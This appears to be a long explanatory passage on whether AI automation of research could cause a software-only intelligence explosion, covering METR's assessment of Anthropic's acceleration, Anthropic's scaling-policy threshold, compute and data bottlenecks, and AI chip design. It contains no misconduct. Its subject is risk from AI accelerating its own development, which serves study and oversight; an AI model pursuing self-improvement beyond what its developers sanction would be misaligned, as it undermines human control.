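In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and stronger models have come out since, but the results are evidence that AI can do all of a project's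 engineering before it can produce research that experts accept.

### How fast algorithms are improving

If AI were making research much faster, the effect might show up in estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves, but these estimates vary widely. Those in the previous section range from 9% a year (doubling every eight years) for improvements that work equally well at any scale, to tenfold a year (doubling every three and a half months) for all software improvements combined. Most estimates for language models are between 2.5-fold and 4-fold a year, or a doubling every six to nine months.

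As with the estimates of r, much of the spread comes from researchers counting different things as better software. Model size also matters, since an improvement may save far more compute on a large model than on a small one.

Most of these estimates are also averages over several years, and much of the data comes from before agents could do useful research. If the pace had doubled in the past year, the averages would barely have changed. Detecting a recent speedup requires frequent measurements from one company, preferably including models it hasn't released.

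### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got access to this kind of data in 2026. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR also examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, records of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

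The previous section's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed comes from this assessment. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though some disagreed.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

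Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it also included newer, unreleased models that only Anthropic and its evaluators could test. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had also been doing that before October 2025. If METR is right, software progress must have accelerated by more than the overall 1.9 times. For example, if compute and software each contributed half of the old rate of progress, and compute's contribution stayed at 0.5, then software's contribution had to rise from 0.5 to 1.4, which is 2.8 times as much.

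METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of these seemed to explain why it continued. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it would soon contribute more independently.

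Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

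Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

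The index has limits even with nothing redacted. It mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, such as coding problems with a known answer, and companies can train models on these more easily than on messy tasks. Scores may therefore rise faster than a model's usefulness in research. They may also miss real progress. 80,000 Hours cites METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores had not accelerated much, even though AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

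### Other explanations for the acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the same scores could imply an acceleration by a factor of only 1.4. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually produce a one-time jump in ability. Without that jump, the remaining trend is less steep. Todd had raised the same possibility earlier in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger. Todd also warned that a single model could be ahead of the trend by chance.

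Ord's explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's confidence that compute was not responsible, but outsiders can't tell who is right because Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute it uses to train each model. METR also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most were around 2. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which were just the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish.

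METR's own estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic may have started from behind, in which case some of its apparent acceleration was catching up with its rivals. Or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which made Anthropic look weaker by comparison. Naam favours the first explanation, but Tadepalli examined public data hoping to cast doubt on METR's result and ended up convinced by it.

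Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much of it came from AI. Their finding could be true even if METR is right about training compute, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data and running agents. Most of that spending buys time on chips. Whether the acceleration came from more inputs or from AI matters a great deal for whether it could happen on a fixed stock of chips, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know how soon Anthropic will have a much better model.

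A single good idea can also speed up progress for a while. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that method. Another idea as important could make the index rise faster even if AI contributed little to finding it.

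### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. To reach it, Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic must make two years of progress in one year, compared with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. Doubling the productivity of individual researchers is not enough to meet the threshold.

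In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

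The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The 9 November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also put that model below the doubling threshold, though it described this assessment as uncertain.

A day later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models or how much acceleration it expected. McCandlish had promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks, and Anthropic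 also said in the filing that more reports would follow.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November that AI still could not create the next version of itself, but might be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the essay and attacks the company's plan to delay its next training run, arguing that no outsider could verify it.

### What would be evidence of a software-only singularity

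A company could pass Anthropic's threshold without being close to a software-only singularity. Anthropic was adding chips throughout the period METR studied, and it could use them to run more agents and experiments. Researchers would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of running more AI to show that software was sustaining its own acceleration.

On a fixed set of chips, the same speed-up might soon fade. In the growth equation with r = 0.5, successive doublings of software take 12, 24 and 48 months. If AI assistance gives a one-time doubling of research speed, they take 6, 12 and 24 months, so the company is back to its original pace after one software doubling. A company that kept buying chips might not notice, because the new hardware would make up for slower software progress.

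METR's estimate compares the period before October 2025 with the period after it. A trend that gets steeper once and then stays straight could fit those data about as well as one that keeps getting steeper. METR did mention signs that some growth rates had recently increased further. If the loop were sustaining itself, the next block of progress that would have taken two years at the old rate might take six months, and the block after that might take three months.

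With more data, Epoch AI's method could help distinguish these cases. It fits several curves to past results, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and tests how well each predicts results left out of the fit. A hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date, as the growth equation does when r is above 1. Still, a good fit to a hyperbola would not show whether software or new chips had caused the acceleration.

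A more direct test would be to give a research team and its AI agents a fixed set of chips for a year or two and record how long each doubling of efficiency took. The team could use better models as it developed them. If the doubling times kept shrinking, that would be strong evidence for the software loop. The team would have to avoid using discoveries from colleagues whose compute was still growing, since otherwise the extra chips would contribute indirectly.

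Companies could also publish measurements that let outsiders separate software progress from hardware progress. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has released the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If OpenAI also disclosed the compute behind each model, outsiders could estimate how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and data. The estimate would still exclude improvements from fine-tuning and scaffolding, which are added after the base model is trained.

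Measuring AI's own contribution requires comparing researchers who have the newest model with researchers who don't. Anthropic has adopted a rule that creates a small version of this comparison. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Two weeks is probably too short to have a measurable effect on progress. But if the company withheld the model from randomly chosen teams for several months, it could see how much a better model speeds up research, which Cunningham and colleagues found the hardest part of the loop to measure.

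Earlier signs might appear in the research itself. As AI took over the work, people would have to intervene less often in agents' long tasks, and experts would start accepting results like the ones they rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Neither sign would prove that progress could accelerate without more chips, but AI can't improve itself without human help while people have to rescue most of the longer projects.

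Any warning from test scores may come late, because a better model takes the tests only after the research that produced it is over. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. Better tests may also be hard to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

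## What could stop the loop on a fixed stock of chips

AI research involves a lot of trial and error. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training a model with it, which uses chips. If a company replaced its researchers with a million AI systems but bought no new chips, it would have many more ideas to test on the same hardware.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson treats the compute bottleneck as the best objection to a software-only singularity. A million good AI researchers would probably waste less compute than a few thousand people do, but a company can remove that waste only once. After that, each new idea takes more experiments to find, and progress slows because the company can't run more experiments on the same chips.

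### How much unlimited labour would help

In this argument, labour and compute are complements, so extra researchers are of little use without extra experiments. Economists often describe such inputs with a "constant elasticity of substitution" formula, which assumes that one input replaces the other equally easily whatever the mix:

speed = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Speed is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, each measured as a multiple of today's level. α is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) measures how well labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. The labour term then contributes almost nothing to the sum, so no amount of labour can push the speed above a ceiling.

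Suppose compute stays at today's level (K = 1), α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. With ten times the labour, L^ρ is about 0.63, so the bracket is 0.82. Raising that to the power of 1/ρ, which is −5, gives a speed of 2.8. A thousand times the labour gives about 10. With unlimited labour, the bracket falls to 0.5 and the speed reaches 32.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
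|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

With a ρ of −1, even infinitely many researchers could only double the pace. With a ρ of 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), and the pace has no upper limit as researchers are added.

According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that a software-only singularity could stop before software became ten times more efficient.

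Davidson sets α, the weight on compute, at 0.5 and considers it less important than ρ, but the ceiling is very sensitive to α. Greenblatt's guess of 0.4 would raise the ceiling from 32 to 98. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put the weight at about two thirds, based on how AI companies divide their research spending. That would lower the ceiling to less than 8.

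Compute can also prevent acceleration without imposing a ceiling. If ρ is zero and compute has a weight of two thirds, labour contributes a third of the growth it would alone, which divides the returns to research (r) by three. This lowers Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, below the threshold of 1.

### Why the formula may not apply

The formula has never been tested on anything like a thousandfold increase in labour. Davidson points out that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only a factor of two or so. With twice the labour, a ρ of 0 gives a speed of 1.41 and a ρ of −0.2 gives 1.40. It would be very hard to tell these apart in messy industrial data, yet with unlimited labour a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 32 and a ρ of 0 gives no ceiling.

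Bottlenecks also tend to look weaker in estimates over longer periods. The growth economist Charles Jones has suggested that a firm with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but people eventually invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. This might take decades in a factory, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

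The economic data are also about having more workers, not smarter ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, which is above the maximum speedup of 5.7 times that a ρ of −0.4 allows even with unlimited labour. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that manufacturing is a poor model for AI research.

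Davidson puts more weight on the possibility that experiments will need less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, and efficiency doesn't let the company run more of these. Davidson answers that the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past decade, because the biggest runs grew much faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

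Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, because trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. This is his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

Finally, AI can improve in several ways, and researchers need only one that works. If new architectures take too much compute to test, they can work on scaffolding or training data instead. A shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks all of these, whereas the formula assumes that research stalls when any input runs short.

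Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would do little to slow the early stages. He thinks it hardly matters which value in this range is correct until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold seems too high, since the predicted speeds after a thousandfold increase are already 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 32 for ρ = 0. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software improves by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year despite the bottleneck.

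A bottleneck doesn't have to stop the loop. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter post noted that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates very quickly, already assumes that compute for experiments is a bottleneck.

### What AI companies' spending shows

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. The estimate is rough, partly because it relies on figures OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over.

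On a fixed stock of chips, running automated researchers would leave less computing time for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Heavy spending on experiments suggests that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show how well more labour could replace them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from companies' past choices. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should then buy a lot more compute per researcher.

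The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this response and equals 1/(1−ρ). Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used 2.58% more compute per researcher. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so labour and compute are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages because the models kept growing, but companies still devoted a larger share of their spending to them, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

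If labour and compute are complements, even a high r can't sustain the loop. Research effort levels off at the ceiling, and in the growth equation progress then accelerates only if β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a human team of constant size would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu leave the question open because neither estimate is reliable. Accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline version were correct. The version that accounts for model size uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never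 changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which may by itself push the estimate towards zero.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of training runs, and some algorithms are much more useful in large runs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient. These included the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network,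 to the transformer, the design used in today's language models. With published estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was still less than a hundredfold.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gain from an early form of the transformer. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 from "Chinchilla" scaling, which increases training data in step with model size. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6.

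The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and measured in doublings, 88% of it came from the two changes that depend on scale. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from companies getting more out of the transformer, invented in 2017, as they bought more chips. If training compute stopped growing, that source of progress would stop too.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson considers the possibility that algorithmic progress would be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, lowering his central value from 1.2 to 0.6, and he agrees it could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

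Dependence on scale also makes good algorithms harder to find. A method that will be very valuable in a large run may look only slightly useful, or even harmful, in a small one. The podcast episode from Forethought raises this as a problem for automated researchers. A company might have a million such researchers, each with a tiny share of the chips, and they might discard an algorithm as important as the transformer because it did badly in their small tests.

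It also weakens Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that in very small training runs, algorithms may have become only about 20 times more efficient over the whole period. If so, the compute needed for small experiments would have fallen much more slowly than the figure of 22,000 implies.

A partial solution is to test each method at several small sizes and see whether its advantage grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's advantage over LSTMs this way, using models of at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by current standards. But they already knew which method would win. Their extrapolation is sensitive to how well LSTMs improve with scale, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The study's coverage also ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

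Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs, but suggest this may be because companies were looking for algorithms to use with their growing supply of chips. A company whose supply had stopped growing would have more reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of small runs, as some academic researchers do now. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

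### The time it takes to train a model

Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days. If every new generation required a run that long, a company could produce only two to four generations a year, however fast its automated researchers worked. A singularity requires the time between generations to keep shrinking towards zero (see the discussion of generation time).

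Eth and Davidson list training time as one of the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with compute for experiments. They argue that more efficient algorithms also allow shorter training runs, so the company can keep speeding up training.

For example, suppose the first run takes 100 days and each generation of AI makes training four times as efficient. The company could use a factor of two to make the next model more capable and the other factor of two to halve the length of the run. Successive runs would take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 days, and even an endless series would take only 200 days. If the company put the whole improvement into capability, each run would still take 100 days, and ten generations would take almost three years. So training time slows the loop but doesn't have to stop it, as long as efficiency improves fast enough to allow both more capable models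 and shorter runs.

On a fixed set of chips, a shorter run also uses less compute. After ten halvings, the run would last less than two and a half hours and use about a thousandth of the original compute. If the best algorithms work well only in large runs, the company couldn't count on another fourfold improvement each time.

Better scaffolding, a round of fine-tuning or faster code for running a model can improve the current generation of models while the next one trains, because none of these needs a long training run. How much this matters depends on how far a company can improve an existing model before it has to train a new one.

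### Data

AI systems may also lack the examples they need to learn research. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, reports this argument from several sceptics. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, points out that AI research involves many skills that people learn on the job, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running enormous computing clusters. People have never written down much of what they know about these skills. Algorithms that learn from fewer examples don't solve this problem if there are no examples to learn from.

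Reed expects that even an ambitious effort to record experts at work, such as having every TSMC employee wear a camera, would need months of data and that the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to stretch the takeoff by several years. A software-only singularity doesn't require AI to run a chip factory, but the same problem could arise with the work of AI researchers.

Companies are spending billions of dollars a year on outside data, much of it for reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and receives an automatic score. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds these environments, told Transformer that human experts are the scarce resource. For instance, he needs top specialists in attacking AI systems to build tasks that train models to resist attacks, and the number he can hire is limited.

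Davidson replies that better software, by definition, gets the same capability from less compute and less data, so the loop doesn't need an ever-growing supply of data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments. He argues that missing examples are less of a problem for AI research than for other work because the AI company does the research itself, so it can see where its systems fail and write exercises to correct them.

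But Forethought allows that a lack of data could significantly delay the point when AI can do all the research. Reed's argument is strongest before that point, while Davidson's optimism is mainly about what happens afterwards. Reed and Davidson could both be right if automation takes years longer than expected and progress then accelerates.

Davidson expects two data problems after automation. First, companies now improve their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good examples, which raises its quality towards that of the best human work. To go further, AI would have to produce examples better than any that exist. Second, today's models learned how transformers work from millions of human-written articles and programs. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it, so AI may at first be worse at using it than it was at using transformers.

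Davidson thinks these data problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so they wouldn't prevent acceleration. In the earlier example with r = 2, successive doublings of software took 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, so progress would still accelerate. He would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

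This argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by 50% with each doubling, because better examples were harder to make, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the one before. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which is some reason to expect a constant handicap, but nobody has measured this for AI systems well above human level.

It also matters how much past software progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of it did, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. If Millidge is right, estimates of r come largely from a period when companies could draw on a huge stock of human writing and expertise. Davidson accepts that forecasts based on such estimates, including his own, would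 be too aggressive if data became much harder to improve.

### Ceilings and growth spurts

Some parts of an AI system have little room for improvement. If a kernel already achieves 50% of the highest possible efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues use this example to explain how AI could cause a temporary "growth spurt". Progress would accelerate while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slow as those parts approach their limits.

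A spurt can also end because the other parts don't improve. Similarly, if researchers spend half their time on code, faster coding can at most double their output. The substitution formula gives the same limit when ρ is −1.

AI will probably be most useful where results take little time and compute to check. A company can find out in minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may need a large training run to judge a new architecture. Fast gains in code could therefore give way to slow progress on architectures, which Gundlach and colleagues consider the main source of past gains.

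A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe provides some evidence of this pattern. An AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept making progress, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result comes from a single run, and a newer model might get further before it stalls.

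Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may have much room left to improve. The Forethought podcast mentions an estimate of the ultimate limit, based on Chinchilla scaling, in which the ideal brain is the size of a honeybee's and learns for a million years, though Tillman doubts this estimate. If the limit is anywhere near that far away, a series of growth spurts could transform AI even if each one ended.

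### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Most of these disagreements are about measurable quantities. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different amounts of compute and comparing how much they improve algorithms. This would avoid the main weakness of company data, which is that compute, staff and model size all grow together.

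A study would need large differences in compute to distinguish between these values of ρ. With equal weights on labour and compute, researchers with a tenth of the usual compute should work 3.2 times more slowly if ρ is 0, and 3.6 times more slowly if it is −0.2. A small study could easily miss that difference. With a hundredth of the compute, they should work 10 times more slowly if ρ is 0, and about 17 times more slowly if it is −0.2.

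Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well algorithms discovered in small training runs work in large ones, which is directly relevant to Gundlach and colleagues' finding. They propose controlled experiments that vary the algorithms and the training data separately, to measure how much software progress comes from data. If most of it does, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

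Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the compute experiment. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses would be weaker evidence, but a company could collect them in a week.

A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study what prevents AI from automating particular research tasks. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve everything. Testing whether an algorithm works at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford.

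## Faster chip design and slow chip manufacture

If an AI company ran short of chips for its experiments, it could have its automated researchers design better ones. Chip design is mostly digital work, so AI could make it much faster without robots or new buildings. But turning a finished design into large numbers of working chips takes most of a year, and much of that time goes to physical processes that AI can't shorten just by thinking faster.

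### From specification to data centre

A chip begins as a specification, which sets out what the chip should do, how fast it should run and how much power it can use. Engineers turn this into a logic design, written in a language that resembles program code. The design describes how data moves between circuits on each tick of the chip's clock, a level of detail called the register-transfer level, or RTL. Other engineers verify the design, mainly by simulating it and looking for errors. Engineers then use software to produce the layout, which sets where every component and wire will go. At "tape-out", the company sends the finished layout to the manufacturer.

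The manufacturer makes a set of masks, the stencils that carry the chip's pattern. A fab, or chip factory, uses them to print circuits onto silicon wafers one layer at a time. Workers and machines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. The company tries its software on the first samples and, if they work, orders chips in volume. The chips go into servers, which go into data-centre racks, as the think tank IAPS explains in *How AI Chips Are Made*.

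| Stage | Usual time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, logic design, verification and layout | 18 months to 3 years | Digital |
| Masks | 2 to 3 months | Partly digital |
| Wafer fabrication | 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips | Physical |
| Packaging and testing | 8 to 10 weeks | Physical |
| Everything from tape-out to volume production | 9 to 12 months if the first samples work | Mostly physical |
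| Installation | Depends on whether the building and its power are ready | Physical |

Estimates of design time vary with the kind of chip. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 months to two years for a custom chip, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years for a high-performance chip made with the latest technology. The time for masks comes from *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a new AI chip architecture.

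The manufacturing figures are older. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, quotes the fabrication time from a 2021 industry account. Silicon Forward's *The Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing Process* takes its packaging and testing time from a 2023 article by Renesas, a chipmaker better known for car and industrial chips than for AI accelerators.

At these speeds, the first samples take 7 to 10 months, and volume production needs another pass through the fab. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* puts the time from tape-out to production at 9 to 12 months. Companies can presumably manage this only by rushing the first wafers and starting volume production before they finish testing.

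The first samples often don't work well enough. According to Synopsys' *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025), at least 58% of custom chips in 2024 needed a "respin", in which the company corrects the design and has the chip made again. Synopsys sells software for avoiding such errors, but the failure rate is even higher in an industry survey that Wang cites, where only 14% of projects succeeded at the first attempt. The two sources probably define success differently.

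### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip, the best-known AI system for chip design, handles one part of layout, which is deciding where to put "macros", large blocks such as memory. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes how AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. It uses reinforcement learning, but it gets a score only after placing every macro, so it needs a great many attempts to learn which placements helped.

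In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers claimed that in under six hours the method could produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on power use, performance and area. Google has used the method in several generations of its TPU chips, which train and run its AI models.

Independent researchers disputed the results. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compares AlphaChip with older methods, including simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and keeps the ones that improve it, but sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that its critics had not trained AlphaChip on other chips first, had given it too little computing power, and had stopped its training too early.

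The critics later revised their assessment to include a pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google had released in August 2024. They also tested a layout with 532 macros, after Google pointed out that it used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500. Simulated annealing still produced shorter wiring and a better overall score than AlphaChip, in a fraction of the time and with less computing power.

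This is fairly strong evidence that AlphaChip isn't the best method for every layout, though outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's own designs. The dispute matters less for how soon a chip arrives, because simulated annealing also lets a computer place the macros, and placement is only one step in a design project that takes years.

### Designs by AI agents

Agents based on language models now try to design entire chips. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. Without human help, it wrote and tested the logic, fixed timing problems and produced a complete layout in 12 hours. The processor was designed to run at 1.48 GHz and performed about as well as a cheap laptop processor from 2011.

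The layout was ready for tape-out, but it was far from a working AI chip. It measures 70 micrometres on each side, while a large AI chip covers about 800 square millimetres, more than 100,000 times the area. The follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), acknowledges that the first agent needed a very precise specification and was weak at reasoning about architecture and timing. Some people in the industry also suspected that the agent's underlying models had been trained on similar open-source processors. The new version took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models, which is at least a less familiar task.

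*Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026) describes a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that took an analogue circuit from its basic structure to a layout, with some agents proposing changes and others checking them. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes an educational programme in which teams used language models to write most of the logic for eleven designs. An earlier project, Chip-Chat, showed that a chip designed in conversation with a language model could be manufactured.

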